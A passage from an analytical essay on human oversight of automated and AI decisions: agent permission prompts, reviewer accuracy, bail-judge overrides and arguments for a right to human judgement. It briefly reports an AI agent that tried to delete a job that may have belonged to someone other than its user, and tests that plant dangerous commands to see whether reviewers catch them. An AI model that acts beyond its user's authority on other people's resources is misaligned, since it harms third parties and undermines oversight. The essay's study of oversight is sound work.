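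Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more attentive. In Yan's experiment, the people who saw ten requests did not block more excessive actions than those who saw eighteen. Eighteen requests may be too few for fatigue to set in. People may also have approved the insurance mainly because it seemed useful, not because they were tired.

People push back when an agent asks a question worth answering. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but 3% of its individual permission requests. A plan lets them say what they want before the agent has done the work. One question about the plan may be more useful than thirty about its steps, but it can't replace every later check, because conditions may change during the work.

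Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a human to approve every action an agent takes. The company sells agents and would benefit if regulators agreed, but the evidence on approvals supports its argument. A company could easily satisfy a rule that only counted approvals, even if users had stopped reading what they approved.

### What a better rule weighs

The cost rule for deferral, which compares the expected loss from an error with the price of a review, also works for agents once it includes the chance that the user notices the error. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an agent has picked the wrong date for a non-refundable €400 ticket, which makes the expected loss €20. A prompt saves €20 on average if the user always spots the mistake, €2.72 if she spots it 13.6% of the time, as the testers did, and €1 if she spots it 5% of the time. Needless prompts earlier in the day make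 this one less valuable because they reduce the attention she gives it. The rule therefore has to count a prompt's effect on later ones, as well as the few seconds it takes to answer.

Mistakes do less harm when they can be undone. If the user can cancel the ticket for free within a day, a wrong date loses her only a few minutes, provided she notices in time. An agent that acts without asking should therefore tell her promptly what it did. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of its agents' actions are irreversible. The estimate relies on Claude's own classification of actions, nearly half of them in software development, but it suggests that users could tolerate being asked before every irreversible step.

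An action's name doesn't show whether someone can reverse it. Deleting a file matters little if there is a backup. Uploading code to a private team folder is routine, but uploading the same code to a public site may expose it permanently. Once an agent has read a private message, no one can undo that.

An action's stakes need to be considered separately from its reversibility, because a reversible action, such as taking a shop's website offline for an hour, can still do damage. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by both reversibility and impact. The gate blocks the worst actions, allows the mildest and sends the rest to a person.

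An agent that is unsure whether it has read a web page correctly can often settle the doubt by checking again, but if it is unsure what the user wants, only she can settle it. Her past approvals are weak evidence of her wishes, since Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. They also recommend that prompts make clear whether an action can be undone, and let users say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.

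### Booking a trip

Suppose a user in Berlin needs to be in Lisbon for a meeting on Tuesday afternoon. She asks an agent to arrange a flight and one night in a hotel for under €400, then goes into a long meeting. In the table, "stop" means the agent doesn't take the step itself.

| Step | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare flights and hotels | Act | There is nothing to undo |
| Check her calendar for clashes | Act if she has already allowed access; otherwise ask | The information is private |
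| Reserve a room with free cancellation | Act, then tell her | It fits the budget and she can cancel |
| Choose between a 6 a.m. flight for €120 and a 9 a.m. flight for €160 | Ask | Only she knows whether the sleep is worth €40 |
| Sign in to the airline's website | Stop | She enters her own password |
| Buy the non-refundable ticket | Ask, showing name, date, price and refund terms | A mistake could cost the whole fare |
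| Add €12 travel insurance | Stop | She didn't request it |
| Email the Lisbon office her arrival time | Ask, showing the text | She can't unsend it |

ChatGPT would probably be stricter about the hotel, because OpenAI says the agent asks before confirming a booking. Asking may be wise while agents still misread cancellation terms.

The agent should send her these questions together. It can do the harmless work first, then put the choice of flight, the purchase terms and the draft email in a single message for her to answer after the meeting. If the fare has risen from €160 to €230 by then, her approval of the old price doesn't cover the new one, and the agent should ask again. She could avoid this by saying at the start that the agent may buy the later flight for up to €170, though it would still need her to sign in.

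### People who get no prompt

All of these prompts go to the user, and none go to the hotel or to the people who wrote the messages an agent reads. In one incident at Anthropic, a user told an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computing system. The agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague, and tried to delete it. Asking the user might have prevented the mistake, but a colleague who owned the job would still have had no say.

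The user may also have too little reason to check carefully. A recruiter whose agent has drafted 200 rejection emails can send them all with one click, and a mistaken rejection harms her much less than it harms the applicant. An agent that considers only the harm to her will ask too rarely, and she may not read closely when it does.

Some protection for third parties is possible without asking them. By default, Claude Code's automatic check blocks changes to shared resources and to jobs that the agent didn't create. Google also tells users they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including its mistakes. This gives a third party who is harmed someone to complain to, if she finds out that an agent was involved. A rejected job applicant might not find out, because she may see only an ordinary email signed with the recruiter's name.

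## Whether human reviewers correct the machine

A human reviewer reduces the number of wrong decisions only if she changes more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a bank's system answers yes or no to 1,000 loan applications and gets 100 wrong. The reviewers reverse 30 of the wrong answers, but they also reverse 45 of the 900 right ones. The bank now has 100 − 30 + 45 = 115 errors.

These reviewers did better than chance, reversing 30% of the wrong answers and only 5% of the right ones. If they had reversed 75 answers at random, the bank would have ended up with about 160 errors. They still made the results worse. The system gave nine right answers for every wrong one, so reversing 5% of the right answers added more errors than reversing 30% of the wrong ones removed.

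If the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and reviewers reverse a share *a* of its wrong answers and a share *b* of its right ones, review reduces errors when *ae* > *b*(1 − *e*). These reviewers break even at an error rate of one in seven, or about 14%. The table shows how they would affect three different systems.

| System's errors per 1,000 cases | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors after review |
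|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 40 | 180 |
| 100 | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| 20 | 6 | 49 | 63 |

A reviewer who helped when the bank bought its system may therefore do harm after an upgrade, even if she works as before. The bank also has to consider how serious the errors are. The review was worth having if each of the 30 corrected mistakes would have made an applicant lose her home and each of the 45 new ones delays a car purchase by a week.

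### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias lowers the share of wrong answers that reviewers catch. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies research on human operators to AI models that use software tools, describes two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when a caseworker stops a benefit because a system wrongly reported undeclared income. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem, such as a forged payslip, because the machine didn't flag it.

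Wrong advice from an AI can make experts perform worse than they would with no advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

Reviewers leave some of the machine's mistakes uncorrected partly because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reviews research finding that people also skip independent checks more often when they have a lot to think about. A form that lets reviewers agree with one click but requires a written paragraph to disagree is likely to worsen automation bias.

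Reviewers can also trust the machine too little, which increases the share of its correct answers that they overturn. Herrmann calls this "under-trust", meaning trust below the system's actual reliability, and points out that it leads to needless checking as well as worse results. It often begins with false alarms. The same reviewer can accept mistakes she can't see and reject correct answers she dislikes, so a general warning to trust the machine less may reduce the first problem and worsen the second.

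### People and AI against the better of the two

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. To compare different tasks, the meta-analysis expresses each difference in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results spread.

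People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54.

The difference is clear in one set of experiments in the meta-analysis, where only the subject matter changed while the task layout, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy stayed the same.

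| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine, which would explain both rows. In more than 95% of the arrangements they studied, a human made the final choice, much as a reviewer does. But many participants were students or online workers, and the results varied too much for the average to predict what will happen in a particular bank or hospital.

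The same three researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find the studies, extract the figures and update the result as new papers appear. By October 2026 the agents had covered 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters had tested the AI alone. The researchers also checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage.

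Because the two analyses share almost no studies, their agreement strongly supports the general pattern. The newer one includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so it probably contains few tests of the latest models. Better models will more often outperform their human reviewers, and in those cases human review has tended to reduce accuracy.

### When the advice is biased

People often propose human review as a protection against discrimination. To test whether it works, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had already done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to repay, so the researchers knew how well each had performed.

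In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe three groups. The first decided alone, the second got advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the third got advice from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this advice might lead them to discriminate.

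The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair and the biased advice, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. The advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals favoured women when working alone and men when advised by the biased AI. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the bias by nationality.

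Gaudeul and colleagues describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. Their participants overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences, so they lost some accuracy without removing the bias. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The participants earned only a few euros, though, and an employer who might face a lawsuit would have more reason to be careful.

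In another hiring experiment, people followed biased advice far more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people completed 1,526 screening tasks, with four minutes in each to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. With no AI, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When simulated AI advice favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Some did so even though they rated the advice as poor or unimportant.

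Much of the difference is probably because Wilson, Sim and colleagues deliberately made the candidates about equally qualified, so participants had no obvious reason to resist the advice. Real recruiters often face a similar choice among several acceptable people, and a biased recommendation may then decide who gets the interview.

### Judges and parole officers

Courts offer evidence from real decisions, but it is hard to tell whether a judge was right to overrule a risk score. If she jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses this problem in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where cases are assigned to judges almost at random. Lenient judges there release people much like those whom strict judges detain, so the paper estimates how the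 detained people would have behaved if released. It then compares each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants.

Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Of the 62 judges in the study, 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. About six judges, or 10%, did better than the algorithm.

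The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for apparently similar defendants, but they differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

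A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives a more favourable picture of human judgement. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports what happened when the court saw a risk tool's recommendation in some bail hearings but not in others. The court's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when it was withheld and in about 25% when it was shown. Seeing it didn't make the decisions more accurate. But the tool alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, and it tended to recommend cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble.

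Differences between the studies help reconcile these findings. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues assessed the tool's recommendations without adjusting them, so they counted a tool that was too strict as inaccurate. Dane County might remove some of those errors by changing the tool's cut-off, without a judge's help. The studies also covered different places and tools, and a human can add more when the tool is weak.

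Parole officers in Georgia seem at first to have improved on their algorithm. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied 8,352 people whose risk scores were near the boundary between two levels of supervision. Officers chose closer supervision than the algorithm recommended for 1,254 of them and lighter supervision for 941. Closer supervision reduced reoffending, while lighter supervision did not significantly change it.

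The first result doesn't prove that the officers spotted the algorithm's mistakes, because closer supervision might have reduced reoffending among anyone near the boundary. The second is better evidence of judgement. If the officers could relax supervision without more crime, they had probably found people who needed less of it, although a study can miss a small increase. *Risk Assessment Overrides*, a separate study of American supervision officers, found that overrides did not improve prediction.

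In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that judges often override risk scores and that the scores have modest effects on decisions. They found no sign that judges rely on the scores too heavily. In Virginia the scores' influence declined over time, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports a similar decline among judges in Kentucky.

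Recommendations can affect a judge who doesn't believe them. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Her results fit the idea that a lenient recommendation protects the judge from blame if the defendant later commits a crime. Training judges to recognise automation bias would do little about that motive, because they may be following the recommendation deliberately.

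### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make flawed systems easier to adopt. An agency can buy a doubtful risk score, promise that an official will check every result, and then blame the official when a result is wrong. Elish describes the same transfer of blame to the operators of vehicles and aircraft.

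Green proposes that agencies carry the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using any algorithm for that decision and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Under such a rule, an agency whose reviewers increased errors from 100 to 115 could not present them as a safeguard against mistakes.

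Human review may have purposes besides accuracy. *Better together*, an article on oversight under the EU's AI Act, considers accountability and empathy as aspects of fairness. If an official signs a refusal, the applicant's lawyer can ask her what she considered and why. But her signature provides accountability only if she had the time and authority to decide otherwise. If she had neither, she is the scapegoat Green warns about.

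Another reply is that reviewers can catch rare, gross errors. A system might confuse two people with the same name, or read a blank field as a debt of a million euros. If this happens once in 1,000 cases, it hardly affects the average, yet almost any clerk who opened the file would notice. Suppose one of the 30 corrected errors was of this kind and would have done 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error. Counting an ordinary error as one unit of harm, the reviewers prevented 129 units and caused 45, even though the number of errors rose.

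There is some evidence that staff catch a machine's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault made a child-welfare screening tool show wrong risk scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that hotline workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. These workers had other information about each family, which a reviewer who sees only a score would lack.

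This reply does more to improve Green's test than to refute it. An agency could report both the total number of errors and the number of gross errors its reviewers catch. It could also let reviewers reverse a result only for stated reasons, such as mistaken identity or a missing fact. This limit would prevent many of the 45 harmful reversals, but it would also restrict the few reviewers who, like the best bail judges, can improve on the machine in ordinary cases.

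A demand for proof that human review works might also lead an agency to show that its reviewers don't help, dismiss them and keep the algorithm. Green's proposal guards against this by requiring the agency to justify the algorithm as well, so legislators who adopted only the oversight requirement would leave people worse protected.

### What improves review

Of the usual remedies, asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's answer has the best experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* cites it as a way to reduce over-reliance. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this and similar designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so employers should expect reviewers to complain about them.

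The method also requires a full human decision for every case, which removes much of the saving that led the bank to automate. It addresses only automation bias. The weaker bail judges went wrong by preferring their own poor judgement, and writing that judgement down first might have made them more attached to it.

A variation is to set the criteria beforehand. Tsuchiya and Baba (2025), in *The Effect of Presetting Decision-Making Criteria by Humans on AI Reliance*, warn that people facing a complex task may not analyse it properly before they turn to the AI. They asked participants predicting students' grades to choose the factors they considered most important. From several models of about equal accuracy, the AI then used one that relied on those factors. Participants' reliance on the AI became more balanced. This evidence is promising but slight, because balanced reliance doesn't guarantee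 fewer mistakes, and people may easily accept a wrong answer from a machine that seems to reason as they do.

The evidence for workload limits is mostly indirect. Reviewers who must decide 400 files in an eight-hour day have 72 seconds for each. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that Green sees such tight schedules and heavy caseloads as a practical obstacle. The research on mental load suggests that reviewers under this pressure will check less. But no study described here tested a cap, and in Yan's experiment with software agents, people with fewer requests to review didn't catch more of the bad ones. An employer could look for a sensible limit by comparing its reviewers' error rates on busy and quiet days.

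The most direct way to measure whether reviewers catch mistakes is to give them test cases whose correct answers the employer already knows. Anthropic did this with its planted dangerous commands, most of which the testers let through. A bank could add false refusals to the queue in the same way. It should also include unusual applications that the system got right, or staff may score well by overruling the system on anything odd. The bank must remove the invented cases before anyone acts on them. So far, there is better evidence that these tests reveal inattention than that they reduce it.

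Studies have produced conflicting results on whether explanations help people use AI. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 one found that people gained more from AI when it gave them. *Trusting the Tool* suggests this is because explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone, but can increase it otherwise. For example, a reviewer can quickly check "the address doesn't match the register" but can't do much with a list of 43 weighted factors.

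Several other measures have support from single experiments or loose associations:

- Employers can make it as easy to correct the machine as to agree with it, given how extra effort discouraged corrections in the labelling experiment.
- In the experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about the job.
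- People and AI did better in the 2026 meta-analysis when they handled different parts of a task, as they did to some extent in the Swedish mammography trial. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this association doesn't prove cause.

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study wanted to know when they should override the AI and whether their past decisions had turned out to be right. Without feedback on past decisions, a reviewer can make the same mistake for years.

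### Reading an override rate

Many organisations already record how often reviewers overrule the machine. The figure takes little effort to collect, but it is easy to misread. In the two invented offices below, reviewers change the same share of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| System's errors | 20 | 150 |
| Wrong answers reversed | 16 | 10 |
| Right answers reversed | 4 | 10 |
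| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors after review | 8 | 150 |

Office A's reviewers catch most of the mistakes and change little else, while Office B's reviewers achieve nothing. The override rate alone therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are careful or that they are rubber-stamping. A careful reviewer has little to change when the system is accurate, and the bail judges' overrides were frequent but mostly harmful.

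Catalonia's prisons use a system called RisCanvi to score inmates on 43 factors and estimate their risk of reoffending. By 2022 it had affected the cases of roughly 7,713 people, according to Euronews (2024). AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that staff's assessments match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases. Staff may be copying the score, or reaching the same view from the same facts. This agreement is more worrying because an outside audit found substantial deficiencies in the system, but agreement alone can't show which assessments staff should have changed.

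To find out whether reviewers correct the machine, an agency could draw a random sample of finished cases, including those that reviewers left unchanged, and have experienced staff decide them again without seeing the machine's answer or the first reviewer's. This would give an estimate of how often reviewers miss the machine's mistakes and how often they replace its right answers with wrong ones. The agency should also break the figures down by the group affected, because an overall override rate would not show differences between groups. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of sentencing in Virginia in which judges' departures from the algorithm's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants.

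Figures for each reviewer would also be useful, given how much the bail judges differed. An agency could let the people who improve on the machine override it freely and require a second opinion from the rest. It would need many cases before ranking anyone, because someone tossing a coin would get at least 12 of 20 overrides right about a quarter of the time.

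## Arguments for and against a right to human judgement

Human reviewers often fail to improve on the machines they check, so accuracy alone gives weak support to a right to human judgement. Defenders of the right also appeal to dignity, justice and responsibility. Many governments have endorsed some form of the right, and *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among them. The law professor Aziz Huq, a leading critic, argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that none of the usual arguments justifies a general right.

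### Four claims

A loan applicant who wants human judgement might be claiming any of four things, from the strongest to the weakest:

1. No machine may judge her.
2. No machine may judge her alone.
3. If a machine judges her, a human must review the result when she asks.
4. The machine's judgement must count for less.

A ban would stop the bank from using a credit score at all. If the rule is only that no machine may decide alone, the bank can use the score, but an employee has to take part in every decision, including those nobody disputes. Review on request costs less because it takes up an employee's time only when an applicant objects, but it helps only people who hear about the decision and complain.

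An applicant may want a machine's score to count for less without objecting to being scored by a machine, or even to software making the final decision. Her claim is a matter of degree, since a bank could cut the score's weight only slightly, from 80% to 70%, or cut it to zero, which would in effect be accepting a ban. Adding a human doesn't necessarily reduce the weight, because an employee can take part in every decision and follow the score every time.

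### Giving a score less weight

Suppose the bank has a credit score and an employee's assessment for each applicant, both out of 100, and approves anyone whose weighted average is at least 60. One applicant has a credit score of 20, but the employee has read her accounts and gives her 80.

| Weight of the score | Weighted average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32 | Refused |
| 50% | 50 | Refused |
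| 30% | 62 | Approved |

She gets the loan only if the score's weight is a third or less. Capping the weight at a third would deny the loan to someone with a score of 80 and an assessment of 20, who needs the score's weight to be at least two-thirds.

A cap on the score's weight can also fail in practice. If the score is 20 and the employee sees it first, she might lower her assessment halfway towards it, from 80 to 50. With the score weighted at one-third, the applicant's average then falls from 60 to 40. This doubles the score's effective weight to two-thirds, although the bank's rules still set it at one-third. The employee therefore has to make her assessment before she sees the score.

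Courts have tried looser limits. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. But it upheld Eric Loomis's prison sentence because the trial judge had given other reasons for it. A judge can usually find other reasons, so a limit like this is hard to enforce unless someone compares the outcomes of people with similar files but different scores.

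An opt-out gives the AI's judgement no weight for people who choose it. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* proposed that people be able to opt out in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate", as the law professor Cary Coglianese notes in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. Opting out is useful only if the human route is reasonably quick and doesn't count against the person who takes it. If mainly people with poor scores opt out, a bank may come to treat opting out as a bad sign. Another option is to let a good score speed up an approval but require other evidence for any refusal.

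### Dignity

The dignity argument starts from the idea, associated with Immanuel Kant, that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. On this view, a machine that judges a person by numbers treats her as a thing, so machines should not judge people. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) gives "super scores", which combine many parts of a person's life, as one possible sign of a violation, but says that nobody has yet worked out criteria for assessing when a system violates dignity.

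The argument's weak step is the inference that judging people by numbers means treating them as things. A clerk who adds up points on a paper form also judges the applicant by numbers, and treats her as a data point just as much. If the wrong lies in reducing her to a few figures, the remedy is to consider more about her or to forbid certain scores, whether a person or a machine does the calculation.

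Huq doubts that people always feel more respected when a human judges them. An official in a busy welfare office may rank a claimant within minutes, talk openly about her failings or dislike her. A machine could be less humiliating, and Huq points to users of a therapy chatbot who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. This is only an illustration, but it shows that concern for dignity can be a reason for either human or machine judgement.

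Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that human flaws do not justify having machines make decisions about people, because these decisions involve special emotional and moral considerations. Their argument is most persuasive when a decision calls for compassion, such as whether to evict a family, and less persuasive for a loan of 5,000 euros, where few applicants expect compassion from the bank.

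Dignity therefore supports giving people a choice more than it supports requiring a human to decide. Someone who would be ashamed to explain her debts to a stranger could choose the machine, and someone who finds machine judgement degrading could opt out. Such a preference can be worth respecting when it is easy to accommodate, even if Huq might call it aesthetic.

### Individual justice

Individual justice means assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can provide it. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) makes the related argument that courts' use of predictions drawn from whole populations is incompatible with the law's commitment to evaluating the particular person.

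Suppose an applicant missed three payments because her employer went bankrupt owing her wages. The model records only the missed payments. Its developers could add a field for bankrupt employers, but the next applicant will have a different reason, and the developers can't list every relevant fact in advance.

Huq replies that people generalise too. A loan officer who sees missed payments as a warning sign is relying on what earlier borrowers did. Having a person decide makes individual justice possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites evidence that experts, including judges, may act much like simple algorithms.

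The argument is stronger for some decisions than for others, and Huq explains why with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner is out but can reasonably guess that the screen is blue, while a friend in front of it can see that it is. Both will usually be right, but only the friend's belief depends on the actual colour.

A system that accuses a claimant of fraud because nine in ten people with her profile cheat would accuse her whether or not she had cheated, so it gives her no reason to be honest. Huq treats this mainly as a problem for the state, which wants to deter fraud. But an innocent claimant surely has a complaint of her own, since the agency is punishing her for what other people did. That complaint is weaker against a lender that predicts repayment, because the lender isn't blaming anyone.

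An accusation requires evidence about the claimant herself, but it doesn't always require a human, because software can read evidence such as payslips. The case for human judgement is strongest when someone has to decide whether an unforeseen fact matters. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* similarly suggests that people may need the power to override a rule when the data contain errors or a case is unusual.

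The law must also give the reviewer some discretion. If a benefit goes to everyone with an income below 1,000 euros a month, she can correct a wrong income figure but can't take the claimant's bad luck into account. Huq points out that human review rarely adds much under such fixed rules. Individual justice requires both a looser standard, such as "undue hardship", and a person to apply it.

Binns warns that individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and that organisations may apply human judgement unevenly. For example, if a bank lets its best customers discuss their cases with a person but relies on automated scores for everyone else, only the best customers receive individual justice.

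### Answerability

A judge can be wrong and still owe the losing side an account of her decision. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, uses this idea to argue against replacing appeal judges with AI. He begins with two doctors described by Plato. One prescribes by trial and error and explains nothing, while the other explains the illness and treats the patient only with his consent. Tasioulas thinks courts should resemble the doctor who explains. His argument runs roughly as follows:

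1. The law treats people as capable of weighing reasons and deciding how to act.
2. To respect that capacity fully, a court must give its reasons, those reasons must actually have produced the decision, and someone must take responsibility for it.
3. A machine can't take responsibility, because it can't commit itself to following the law.
4. A machine that replaces the judge therefore can't fully respect the people it judges.

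Many accurate systems fail the requirement that the reasons for a decision actually produce it. Researchers found that one image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Lex Machina, which predicts the results of American patent cases, uses data such as the names of the judges and law firms. Its predictions may be excellent, but a court could hardly justify ruling against someone because of her law firm.

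The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would accept an AI judge if its written opinions persuaded a panel of experts, regardless of how it reached its decisions. Tasioulas compares a justification to "fool's gold" if it had no influence on the decision.

Tasioulas agrees that humans remain answerable for AI systems, since people design and approve them, but he distinguishes answering to everyone for a system from answering to one litigant for her case. He also considers the objection that human judges are black boxes who rationalise their decisions afterwards. He replies that humans can at least live up to the ideal, which gives people something to hope for, though this is little comfort to a litigant whose judge does not live up to it.

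A human may sign a ruling without having had much time to judge the case. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for a tool that would read hearing transcripts and evidence and recommend a ruling on a claim for unemployment benefits, cutting the time from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agreed would sign the ruling. If she disagreed, she would revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. At five minutes each, she could issue 96 rulings in an eight-hour day instead of two or three. A claimant could ask her to defend any of them, but the reasons would be the tool's, and she would have had little time to decide whether she agreed with them.

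The best argument for a human decider is answerability, because a machine that explains its judgements better still can't take responsibility for them. This argument is clearest for courts and public agencies, which apply the law in everyone's name. Kawashima (2019) goes further in *"Human Orientation" in an AI society*, a comment on Japan's draft principles. He argues that humans must bear the ethical responsibility for judgements that affect human life and not pass it on to a machine.

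Other organisations, such as banks, may be able to satisfy people even if software makes the first decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that accuracy alone doesn't make people accept an AI's power over them as rightful, because they also want reasons they can follow and a credible second look. Where a system can't explain every decision, Abiri suggests stable published principles, short letters giving reasons for serious decisions, and a predictable way to contest them.

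### Error correction

Catherine Taylor applied for federal housing assistance in Arkansas, and an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. The story, which Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, suggests a simple argument: machines make mistakes, the people they judge often know facts that would reveal those mistakes, and a human can listen to those people.

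Huq objects that applicants whom the system rightly refused will also appeal, hoping to persuade an official. He calls them "Elizabeth Taylors". He also expects wealth, education or social class to be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the case.

The rules of evidence can matter more than the presence of a human reviewer. Suppose a housing agency refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. Of those 50, 20 appeal, as do 95 of the people it rightly refused. If the reviewer grants 16 of the valid appeals and 19 of the invalid ones, the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 53. If the agency asks for documents, and the reviewer still grants 16 valid appeals but only four invalid ones, the number falls to 38.

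The other 30 people whom the agency wrongly refused never appealed, so only a better system would help them. Huq would put the effort into improving the system. But Taylor needed somewhere to live and could not wait for the agency to improve its data. An agency also learns from appeals where its data are wrong, and Huq accepts that individual reviews can help diagnose wider faults.

Human review may be weakest where the system has the best reputation. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, points out that a reviewer who overrules a system known to outperform people has to explain to her employer why it failed this time, but she doesn't have to explain confirming its decision. Sarra therefore expects her to confirm it every time. He concludes that a right to contest must involve more than human intervention.

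The need to correct errors is therefore a reason to have a good procedure for checking disputed facts, carried out by whichever person or program checks them best. In a case of mistaken identity, that might be an employee who makes a phone call or a program that compares two registers.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, instead of a right to a human decision. He uses "calibrated" more broadly than engineers do. The system must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the industry's usual standards, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. Coglianese agrees with this approach and thinks people may one day demand a right to be judged by machines.

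Huq argues largely by comparing machines with real officials. A defendant without legal training may find the criminal courts as baffling as an algorithm. Officials have biases too, and a developer can correct a biased program centrally, whereas an agency would have to change its officials one by one. Huq also cites American federal sentencing. After the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew, almost doubling in some places. The example is suggestive, but the guidelines set punishments rather than making predictions, and a gap between two sentences doesn't show which one was wrong.

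Huq tentatively proposes a right to a sound system, but one person would find it hard to use. A refused applicant can't tell from a letter whether the training data were flawed, so she would need access to audits or a regulator to act for her. A system can also pass every audit and still misjudge her. Huq answers that an error doesn't necessarily wrong the person it affects, since criminal courts accept some mistaken convictions when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt instead of certainty. But criminal courts also hear appeals, and a legislature could give people both a right to a sound system and a right to have mistakes in their own cases corrected.

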